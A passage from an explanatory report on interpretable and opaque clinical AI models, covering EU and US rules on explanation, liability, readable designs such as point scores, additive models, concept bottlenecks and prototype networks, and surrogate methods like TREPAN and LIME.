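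It also matters whether physicians can reverse what they did if the model was wrong. Barzilay and the radiologist Constance Lehman built a network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. In a test on about 4,000 women, it substantially outperformed the standard method. A high score could justify extra screening, which a woman can stop at any time, but on its own it would be a poor reason to remove healthy breasts.

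A missing explanation is a reason to gather more evidence before acting, if there is time. For decisions that can't wait, the hospital or emergency service should agree beforehand on how staff will respond to the model's output. For example, Copenhagen's dispatchers could have had a rule to respond to an alert by telling the caller to start chest compressions if the caller's second answer was still unclear. Compressions can injure a person whose heart is beating, but delaying them during a cardiac arrest is far more dangerous. The service could then test the rule and the system together.

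Finally, a physician needs an explanation much less if she can check the answer independently. Chan compares this to using a spellchecker, since a writer can recognise a misspelling once the program points it out. He permits physicians to use opaque models in this way, and otherwise only for desperately ill patients who have little to lose and agree to the risk. His rule can still allow models that detect what physicians cannot see, if physicians can confirm the finding another way. For example, a cardiologist can't find atrial fibrillation in a tracing of a normal heartbeat, but she can check a model's finding by giving the patient a portable monitor and waiting for the irregular rhythm to return.

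A physician cannot check a five-year prediction before acting on it, nor can she check a model's advice when she must decide urgently whether to operate. She then has only the model's track record and what she knows about the patient. If that record comes from patients unlike hers or from a different kind of decision, she should not let the model override her own judgement.

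## Meeting legal demands for explanation

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans opaque diagnostic models, and neither has a general rule that physicians must be able to say why a model flagged a particular patient. Both do have rules about "transparency", "explanation" or the "basis" of a recommendation, and these words can mean different things:

- An account of the system describes what the model is for, what data it learned from, what inputs it needs and where it is likely to fail.
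- An account of one output identifies what it was about this patient that led to this result.
- Evidence of performance shows how often the model is right, and for which patients.

A company can describe the system and give evidence of how well it performs even if nobody understands how the model reaches its outputs. Explaining a single output is much harder when the model is opaque.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

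The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This requirement covers nearly all software that informs diagnostic decisions, so most diagnostic models sold in the EU will be high-risk. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Commission guidance takes into account the realistic ways a product could fail as well as its stated purpose.

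Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its "deployer", here usually a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required inputs. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

That qualification suggests that a model without such features can comply. On this reading, a physician can interpret an output of 80% if she knows what the probability refers to and how well calibrated it is. On a stricter reading, she also needs to know what produced it. Courts have not had to choose between these readings because the duty does not yet apply.

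Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it, and they must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not make them compulsory. A hospital could probably meet its share of these duties with an opaque model if it trained its staff well and gave them time to disagree. Giving them time would be difficult with a system like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts, where a dispatcher has only seconds to decide.

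Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, but not ordinary diagnosis. A patient whom a triage program wrongly ranked as less urgent might therefore have a right under Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram a network misread would not. Even when the right applies, the hospital would have to explain the decision, but not necessarily the network's calculations.

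### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The law firm Freshfields lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date applies to diagnostic devices. A triage program that is also a medical device may fall into both groups, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

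Freshfields explains that the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not going to be ready in time. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), however, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

Some devices that hospitals use may not meet Article 13 even after August 2028. The Act exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A network bought in 2027 might therefore never need to comply. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a reform that would remove medical devices from the group to which these duties apply directly. If it becomes law, Articles 13 and 14 in their present form may not apply to most diagnostic devices.

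EU device law already requires clinical evidence and instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and risks, but it does not require an explanation of each output.

### The right to information about automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based *solely* on automated processing, with stricter conditions when the decision uses health data. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

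The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated them a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to show it to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

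The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. A hospital can do this for some opaque models by running them again with one input changed. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 35%, and the figure falls to 12% when the hospital replaces her creatinine with a normal value. She learns something specific about her own result without anyone having to read the network's weights. A single comparison can still mislead, because the effect of creatinine may depend on her other results. The method is also much less useful for scans, since a patient learns little from being told that a different pixel would have changed the output.

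This right may not apply to most diagnoses, because a physician considers the model's output and makes the decision. But the physician's involvement must be real. In an earlier case, C-634/21, the Court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers a diagnostic probability that physicians almost always follow. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

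### When US software escapes device regulation

In the United States, being able to review the reasons for a recommendation can determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. A 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

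1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

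A network that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition because it analyses an image. Adding a heatmap, or even a perfect explanation, would not change that. For the same reason, a network that looks for atrial fibrillation in heart tracings is a device.

Suppose an alert appears when a patient's potassium is above 5.5 and she is taking a drug that raises it. The alert shows the potassium result, the drug, the rule and the guideline behind it, and suggests that the physician review the prescription. It probably meets all four conditions, because it analyses no image or signal and the physician can check every step. The alert could even recommend one specific action. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, under the 2026 guidance, FDA will not enforce device requirements merely because software gives a single recommendation, if that is the only clinically appropriate one.

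An alert with equally clear rules may still be a device if it warns of an emergency, because the physician may not have time to read them. National Law Review notes that FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can really review the basis for the alert.

The hardest case is an opaque model that uses only age, diagnoses and laboratory values already in the patient's record. It may meet the first three conditions, so the question is whether it meets the fourth. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A developer could provide all of this for an opaque model. But the statute refers to the basis for the *recommendations*, and a description of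 the training data doesn't let a physician check why the model flagged a particular patient. A developer who relied on documentation alone would take a considerable risk.

Printing the model's formula may not be enough either. A physician could calculate the result of the evolved formula that subtracted potassium from creatinine, but she could not judge whether the subtraction made medical sense.

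A model that fails the test can still reach the market if its developer follows the rules for devices, under which FDA looks mainly at evidence of safety and effectiveness. FDA has cleared many opaque networks this way. An interpretable model may avoid the FDA review that an opaque one usually has to go through.

### The disappearing label in US health records

A separate US rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, these include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known limits are. Developers must also manage the tool's risks and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule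 Fact Sheet* (2024), publicly disclose how they do so.

The government is abolishing these requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification program, finalised a rule called HTI-5 in October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

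The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the earlier proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Most commenters opposed removing the labels. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor these tools, not physicians at the bedside.

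Those commenters have the better argument. A label listing the training population could warn a children's hospital that the developer had trained the model only on adults, even though it would not explain a sepsis alert to a physician. Many of these tools also fall outside FDA review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record how often staff override the tool.

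A Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance shows why such records matter. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after review by human clinicians. These were coverage decisions rather than diagnoses, but comparing the two rates revealed a serious problem without explaining the AI's individual outputs.

### What an opaque but well-documented model can satisfy

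The table assumes that the developer has tested the model thoroughly and published a full description of it.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Can the opaque model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Account of the system and evidence of performance | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can oversee and override the system | Probably, with trained staff and enough time |
| AI Act, Article 86 (emergency triage, not ordinary diagnosis) | Account of one decision and the AI's role in it | Perhaps, if staff can give the main reasons for the decision |
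| GDPR, Article 15 (solely automated decisions) | Account of how a person's data led to the result | Perhaps for named findings, with difficulty for images |
| US exemption from device rules | A basis for each recommendation that a professional can review | Doubtful for record data, no for images |
| FDA review of devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Yes |
| US health-record rule, until 28 December 2026 | Account of the system and evidence of performance | Yes |

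None of these rules sets a technical test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so a developer might try to meet a demand to explain one output with an explanation that is merely plausible. The ruling in C-203/22 leaves less room for this because it requires an explanation of the principles *actually* applied, but someone would still have to check that the explanation describes those principles.

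### What remains uncertain about liability

A developer that complies with these rules may still have to compensate a patient who is harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient can claim against the developer without proving negligence. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Opacity may therefore make a claim harder for the developer to defend.

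In Europe, national law rather than the directive determines whether the physician was negligent. In the United States, it depends mostly on state law, and courts generally ask whether she acted as a reasonably careful physician would have. The European Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

It remains unclear how courts will apply this standard to an opaque model. A physician may be blamed whether she follows the model's output or rejects it. As more physicians use a model, it may become easier to argue that a careful physician would have followed it.

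The US exemption assumes that a physician can review the basis for a software recommendation and does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. If she accepts it without reviewing that basis, a patient's lawyer could argue that she skipped a check the software was designed to allow. An opaque device gives her no such basis to review, so a court might instead examine whether she used the device for its approved purpose and considered other evidence. She can partly protect herself by recording which version of the model she used, its output, and why she followed or rejected it.

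## Choosing a model that can be read from the start

A developer can avoid many of the problems of opaque models by choosing a design that physicians can read. When the inputs are named findings, such as age or blood pressure, the main choices are short evolved rules, point scores and additive models. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks are attempts to make image models readable, but part of each remains opaque.

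### Point scores

A point score gives each finding a small whole number of points, and the total corresponds to a risk. 2HELPS2B, for example, estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Some of these seizures have no visible signs and show up only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues developed the score from 5,427 EEG recordings of 4,772 patients at three US hospitals (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

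| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |

The predicted risk is 5% for a score of 0, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for scores of 1 to 5, and more than 95% for 6 or 7.

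Suppose a confused patient had a seizure last year, which gives her 1 point. Her EEG shows discharges on one side of the brain (1 point) that repeat 2.5 times per second (1 point). Her total is 3, so her risk of a seizure is 50%. If brief rhythmic bursts appear later in the recording, she gets 2 more points and her risk rises to 88%. These risks fit the formula that networks use to turn a total into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the total minus 3. Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

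Developers of older scores often chose the points by hand or rounded the weights of a regression model. Struck and colleagues built 2HELPS2B with RiskSLIM, a program that searches directly for the best model with whole-number weights and at most six findings. A standard regression method under the same limits ranked patients about as well, with an AUC of 0.821 against 0.819 for 2HELPS2B, but its average calibration error was 8.9%, compared with 2.7%.

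The score also did well on new patients. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested it on 2,111 people at six hospitals and found an AUC of 0.804 and a calibration error of 4.0%. They also calculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure during that hour. Only 3.1% of those with a score of 0 later had a seizure. The researchers consider one hour of monitoring enough for these patients, but recommend 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for higher scores. The study excluded patients monitored after a cardiac arrest, so these recommendations may not apply to them.

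The main weakness of point scores is that they are coarse. Repeating discharges on one side of the brain and slow waves on one side each earn one point, but in the 2017 data, seizures occurred in 44% of recordings with the first pattern and 28% of those with the second. In both studies, 34% of patients with a score of 2 had seizures, although the score predicts 27%. Someone trained to read EEGs also has to identify the patterns before anyone can add up the points.

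A simple score is also easy to reuse for other purposes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether that score is related to recovery and death in critically ill patients. Even if it is, the score's percentages would be risks of seizure, not death.

### Additive models and how to correct them

A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

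log-odds = constant + f1(age) + f2(blood pressure) + … + a few pairwise terms, such as f12(age, blood pressure)

The log-odds is the z in the formula above. Training determines the shape of each curve, which the developer can print as a graph. To see how the model reached a prediction, a physician reads one number from each graph and adds them up. A pairwise term covers two findings whose effects depend on each other. It could represent the earlier rule that a diagnosis applies when exactly one of two findings is present, and a physician could read it from a table with four cells.

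The additive model for pneumonia had learned the misleading asthma pattern. *GAM Changer* (2021) introduced a program for correcting such patterns, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician on the research team used it on the pneumonia model. The age curve showed two suspicious changes in risk, a drop for patients over 100 and a jump between the ages of 86 and 87 that raised the predicted probability of death by 4.89%. Physicians would expect a gradual rise, so the team replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. The program can also raise the part of the curve above 100 to the level for ages 98 to 100.

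Suppose, as an invented example, that the age curve adds 0.5 to the log-odds at every age from 81 to 86, and 1.1 at 87. For a patient aged 84, the constant and the other curves add up to −2.0, so her log-odds is −1.5 and her predicted risk is 18%. The straight line adds 0.8 at age 84 instead of 0.5, which raises her log-odds to −1.2 and her predicted risk to 23%. The physician can see which patients the edit affects and by how much.

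The team also set the effect of asthma to zero. They call this edit conservative because asthma might well *raise* the risk. Deleting asthma from the records and retraining the model could have worked less well, since the model might have learned the same pattern in the curve for a related finding, such as wheezing.

These corrections depend on medical judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* acknowledges that only further causal research could establish the true effect of age. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human behaviour or policy. As with asthma, he thinks the age curve needs repair only if physicians will use it to choose treatments. An edited model may score worse on old records because they contain the pattern the physician removed. Developers therefore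 need to validate it again, if possible on patients whose treatment did not follow the old pattern.

Additive models can also become too complicated to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that popular methods often learn pairwise terms with contours so irregular that users can't interpret them or check them against what they know. The paper's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as standard models that include them.

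The usual additive model also has no terms for interactions among three or more findings. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such complex interactions dominate the data.

### Concept bottlenecks

Neither design works directly on pixels, because pixels have no clinical meaning by themselves. A concept bottleneck model first uses a network to score named clinical signs, such as whether a breast mass has an irregular shape or a spiculated (spiky) margin. A second step, usually a simple one, then predicts the diagnosis from these scores alone. If a radiologist sees that the margin is smooth, she can correct the spiculation score and get a new probability of cancer. The network that scores the signs is still opaque, but she can check each score against the image.

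The scores may contain information about more than the features they are named after, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network gives "spiculated margin" a score of 0.80 for a spiky mass, but 0.85 if the image also looks like it came from a hospital that treats many cancer patients. A radiologist would read both scores as "probably spiculated". But if the second step gives this score a weight of 20, the extra 0.05 adds 1 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.7. The model is using the hospital as a shortcut, but only the margin appears in its explanation.

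Leakage is a particular danger when developers train both steps together, because training then rewards any information in the scores that improves the diagnosis. They can reduce it by training the first step only to match radiologists' labels, and by rounding each score to yes or no before the second step. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.80 and 0.85, but it would also discard real uncertainty about the margin. A shortcut could still turn a "no" into a "yes". Developers can check for leakage by replacing the predicted signs with radiologists' own readings. If the diagnoses become much less accurate, the scores may have contained other information.

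A bottleneck also fails if its list of signs is incomplete. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* that subtle cues in a breast image may worry radiologists even when each listed sign looks harmless. Labels for the signs are also often missing or inconsistent. Their system, MedCBR, uses BI-RADS, the standard guideline for describing breast images and grading suspicion of cancer. During training, a language model that can read images writes a report on each image using its labelled signs, its diagnosis and the guideline. A network then learns to match images with these reports while predicting the signs and whether the mass is malignant.

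However, MedCBR predicts cancer directly from the network's internal representation of the image and predicts the signs separately, so it is not a true bottleneck. Another language model then writes an explanation from the cancer probability, the signs and the guideline. If a radiologist corrected "spiculated" to "smooth", the explanation might change but the probability of cancer would not. The explanation is therefore post-hoc, and the signs it cites may not have led to the prediction.

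### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a diagnosis by comparing parts of the image with examples it has learned. It first converts each small region into a list of numbers, as any image network does. It then measures how similar each region is to each prototype, which is another list of numbers that developers can tie to a region of a real training image. According to Le and colleagues, whose survey covers prototypes in medical imaging, there are two common measures of similarity:

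- the negative squared distance, −‖z − p‖²
- the cosine similarity, (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

z stands for the region and p for the prototype. If z is (0.8, 0.6) and p is (1, 0), the negative squared distance is −(0.2² + 0.6²) = −0.4, and the cosine similarity is 0.8. An exact match would give a distance of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

For each prototype, the network usually keeps the similarity of the best-matching region, or the average of the best few. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a mammogram has a similarity of 0.8 to a spiky-margin prototype with a weight of 2, and 0.3 to a smooth-margin prototype with a weight of −1.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.45 = 1.15. Adding a constant of −0.5 gives log-odds of 0.65, which is a 66% probability of cancer. The radiologist can look at both matching regions beside their prototypes and see how much each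 contributed.

Grote discusses a mammography network of this kind built by Alina Barnett and colleagues. Radiologists marked the margins of masses on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using irrelevant regions. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote still prefers this design to an ordinary heatmap because it is closer to how clinicians reason, whereas a heatmap shows them where to look but not what to look for.

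A convincing match between an image region and a prototype can still be misleading. The numbers that represent a region may depend on pixels outside the box shown to the radiologist, because a deep network combines information from a wide area. Two regions with similar numbers may also look unrelated to a physician. Prototypes can capture shortcuts, such as text markers on X-rays or coloured patches beside a mole. One design, PIP-Net, lets users disable such a prototype by setting its weight to zero. Some networks also have a second branch that bypasses the prototypes, so the matches account for only part of the prediction.

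Researchers have rarely tested for these problems. The survey, which covers papers up to November 2026, examined 101 core papers chosen from 486. Of the 101, 26 gave explicit explanations that a user can inspect, 20 by showing parts of images and six by showing whole cases. Four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. One checked whether the highlighted region produced the similarity score, and three checked whether the evidence shown affected the prediction. None did both, although an explanation could pass either test and fail the other.

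Explanations are scarce partly because many of the 101 papers use prototypes to make up for a shortage of labelled images. None of the 27 papers on outlining organs or tumours offers explanations of this kind, compared with 17 of the 22 on classification and diagnosis. The low number of faithfulness tests is harder to excuse, because all 26 papers concerned present explanations. Only four of the 26 report results on data from a source not used in training. Reader studies are even rarer, and only one, on estimating the age of a fetus, involves clinicians.

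### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers have assumed that a readable model must be less accurate. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that developers often had to choose between accuracy and intelligibility, and offered additive models as a way to avoid that choice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop 2HELPS2B, denies that there is a general trade-off. In the review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues argue that most methods do about equally well on tabular data (records made up of named findings), and that image networks can become much more interpretable without losing accuracy. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend using interpretable models wherever possible instead of explaining opaque ones.

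Grote is sympathetic to Rudin's claim but doubts that it holds everywhere. The studies in which AI first matched specialists at reading medical images all used deep networks, and he thinks regression or a decision tree is unlikely to replace them. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which relies on simple models like these, from moderate interpretability, which builds readable parts into a deep network. For images, only the moderate kind seems realistic to him. He also notes that Rudin's claim is empirical, so it would be refuted for any task where a new opaque model clearly outperformed the readable ones.

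The evidence from tabular records mostly supports Rudin. On pneumonia data, *GAM Changer* reports an AUC of 0.853 for an additive model, 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest. The last two are opaque models that combine many decision trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compared models on datasets where the task was to predict a number, which is different from diagnosis. The explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, ranked best among the established readable models and ahead of XGBoost.

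*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and evolved formulas were best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best on the 79 datasets that involved sorting cases into two groups, a task closer to diagnosis. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. But its results suggest that a developer should try several readable designs before concluding that none is accurate enough.

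Some readable models are less accurate than opaque ones on tabular records. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a network whose internal features have names. The network matched opaque models on two datasets, but on another it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost and a random forest. It also depends on sparse autoencoders, whose named parts may not be real. Plain logistic regression performed much worse than a neural network on one of the earlier pneumonia datasets. Very short models can also lose some accuracy. When Struck and colleagues removed the limits on their regression model, it used 21 variables and its AUC rose to 0.837, from 0.819 for 2HELPS2B. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient with seizures and one without, the longer model would rank about 18 more correctly, but nobody could add up its score by hand.

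For images, the cleanest comparison tests the same network with and without the readable part. Harmanani and colleagues made this comparison for concept bottlenecks on breast ultrasound, mammograms and photographs of birds.

| Model | Ultrasound, AUC | Mammograms, AUC | Bird species, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without named signs | 0.935 | 0.824 | 85.7% |
| Same network with a true bottleneck | 0.918 | 0.818 | 67.0% |
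| MedCBR | 0.942 | 0.840 | 86.1% |

The bottleneck reduced performance only slightly on breast images, and differences this small could be due to chance. Performance can fall much further when the named signs don't contain enough information for the task, as happened when the task was to tell 200 bird species apart. MedCBR's diagnosis bypasses the signs, so its better results don't show that a bottleneck leaves performance intact. A version that used signs chosen by a language model instead of experts' labels had an AUC of only 0.60 on ultrasound.

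The evidence on prototype networks is weaker. Le and colleagues report that several match opaque models on their own test data, though their designs and training are more complicated. But papers often change the underlying network and the training data along with the prototypes, so their results do not isolate the effect of readability on accuracy. Grote raises the same problem about the mammography network, since it was unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same images.

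Rudin's position is therefore well supported for tabular records, although developers still need to check each case. For medical images, making the final step readable may reduce accuracy only slightly, but no design discussed here makes the whole path from pixels to diagnosis readable. Grote would usually accept some loss of accuracy on test data for a model whose behaviour is better understood and more stable between hospitals. That is reasonable if tests at several hospitals confirm that the model is more stable.

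### Which design to try first

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. The best starting point depends on the data and on what physicians may need to correct.

| Data | Try first | What a physician can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about ten named findings, for use at the bedside | Point score | The points for a finding |
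| Dozens of named findings | Additive model with few pairwise terms | One curve, for all patients |
| Images with signs that experts have labelled | True concept bottleneck | One sign, for one patient |
| Images without labelled signs but with recognisable parts | Prototype network | A prototype based on a shortcut |

The number of inputs matters because someone has to check the curve for each one. The pneumonia data had 46 findings, and a physician could look through 46 curves in an afternoon. She could not check all 1,035 pairs of findings, so the developer should include only the pairs that clearly improve results on new patients. With hundreds of findings, even the single curves are too many to check, and the developer should first measure how much accuracy the model loses with fewer findings.

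The ability to correct a model should count most when the records reflect past treatment, as they did for pneumonia. An additive model is then worth a small loss of accuracy, because physicians can find and repair a dangerous pattern before anyone uses the model. Correction matters less when a biopsy or another reliable test supplied the labels and earlier treatment could not have affected them. A hospital then has good reason to use an opaque model if it does clearly better than the best readable one on the hospital's own patients.

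## Fitting a readable surrogate to an opaque model

A hospital that keeps an opaque model can try to describe its behaviour with a surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate it. Developers run many cases through the opaque model, record its outputs, and train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to predict those outputs. They do not use the patients' true diagnoses to train the surrogate. They only need to query the opaque model, so the method also works on a commercial product whose weights are secret.

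A surrogate needs separate scores for accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the surrogate matches the true diagnosis, and fidelity is how often it matches the opaque model, whether or not the model is right. A surrogate that copied every output of an inaccurate model would have perfect fidelity but poor accuracy. When the outputs are probabilities, researchers often measure fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the opaque model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the average output.

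### Trees, rules and formulas for the whole model

A global surrogate imitates the opaque model for all patients. An early example is TREPAN, a 1996 program that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes how it chooses which branch to extend next. TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A branch that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

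An ordinary tree-building program has too few patients to work with in the lower branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial patients and using the network to diagnose them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. A question may be "does the patient have at least two of these three findings?"

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on the records of 303 patients, some of whom had heart disease. The network was 84.5% accurate. The tree TREPAN extracted from it was 81.8% accurate and agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. C4.5, which learned a tree directly from the diagnoses, was only 71.0% accurate. Another program that learned from the diagnoses but could use the same kind of test at each branch as TREPAN reached 74.6%, so most of TREPAN's advantage seems to have come from learning from the network.

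The tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of patients. Because there were only two possible answers, one model was right whenever they disagreed. Only the network was right for about 4.3% of all patients, and only the tree for about 1.6%. Those 4.3% are the main reason to use the network, but the tree cannot explain the network's answer for any of them.

Rule extraction has the same aim but produces if-then rules. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes an influential 1995 framework that made fidelity one of four criteria for judging such rules. Craven and Shavlik had found that methods limited to conditions joined by AND typically produced too many rules for anyone to understand.

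Genetic programming can search for a surrogate formula if the fitness score rewards agreement with the opaque model instead of with the diagnoses. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (2020) evolves formulas this way, and *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (2022) does so for neural networks. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) combines the evolutionary search with gradient descent. An evolved surrogate can be as hard to read as any other evolved formula, so developers need to limit its length too.

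### What a high fidelity score can hide

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the opaque model on 970 of 1,000 patients. If all 30 disagreements fall among the 60 patients with weakened immune systems, its fidelity is 97% overall but 50% for those 60.

A dangerous fault may affect even fewer people. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults in models that predict patients' outcomes after a stroke. In one model they reversed the effect of unconsciousness, so that it lowered the predicted risk of death or dependency. This affected only 1% of patients but changed their predicted odds by a factor of about 47 on average. A surrogate that missed the fault could still match the model for the other 99%.

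Fidelity can also differ between groups of patients. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a small decision tree to imitate a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The tree's fidelity differed between men and women by only 1.2 percentage points when measured by yes-or-no agreement, but by 8.1 points when measured by AUC. On a dataset of law students, an additive model's agreement with a neural network was 13.5 points lower for the worst-affected racial group than on average.

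Perfect fidelity does not prove that a surrogate uses the same findings as the original model. *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that when findings are correlated, a surrogate can match every output while relying on entirely different ones. Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from the make of a portable scanner, which the hospital uses only for patients too ill to walk. A surrogate could instead use whether the patient is too ill to walk and give identical outputs at that hospital. It would look medically sensible and conceal the network's shortcut. Their outputs would differ only at a hospital that used the portable scanner for everyone.

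### LIME, step by step

A tree short enough to read may be too simple to match a complicated model everywhere. A local surrogate only has to match it near one patient. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's data, for instance with some findings removed.
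2. Ask the opaque model for its output on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the real patient. The usual formula is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the "kernel width", sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a small linear model to the outputs, so that the sum of weight × (opaque output − surrogate output)² is as small as possible.

LIME's explanation is the list of weights in the linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a flu prediction in which sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. They also tested LIME on models they already understood, which classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words from each review. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. This shows that it can identify the inputs a simple model relies on, but a deep network is a harder case.

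### A model with four numbers

Suppose an opaque model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two findings, fever and an infiltrate (a cloudy patch on the X-ray).

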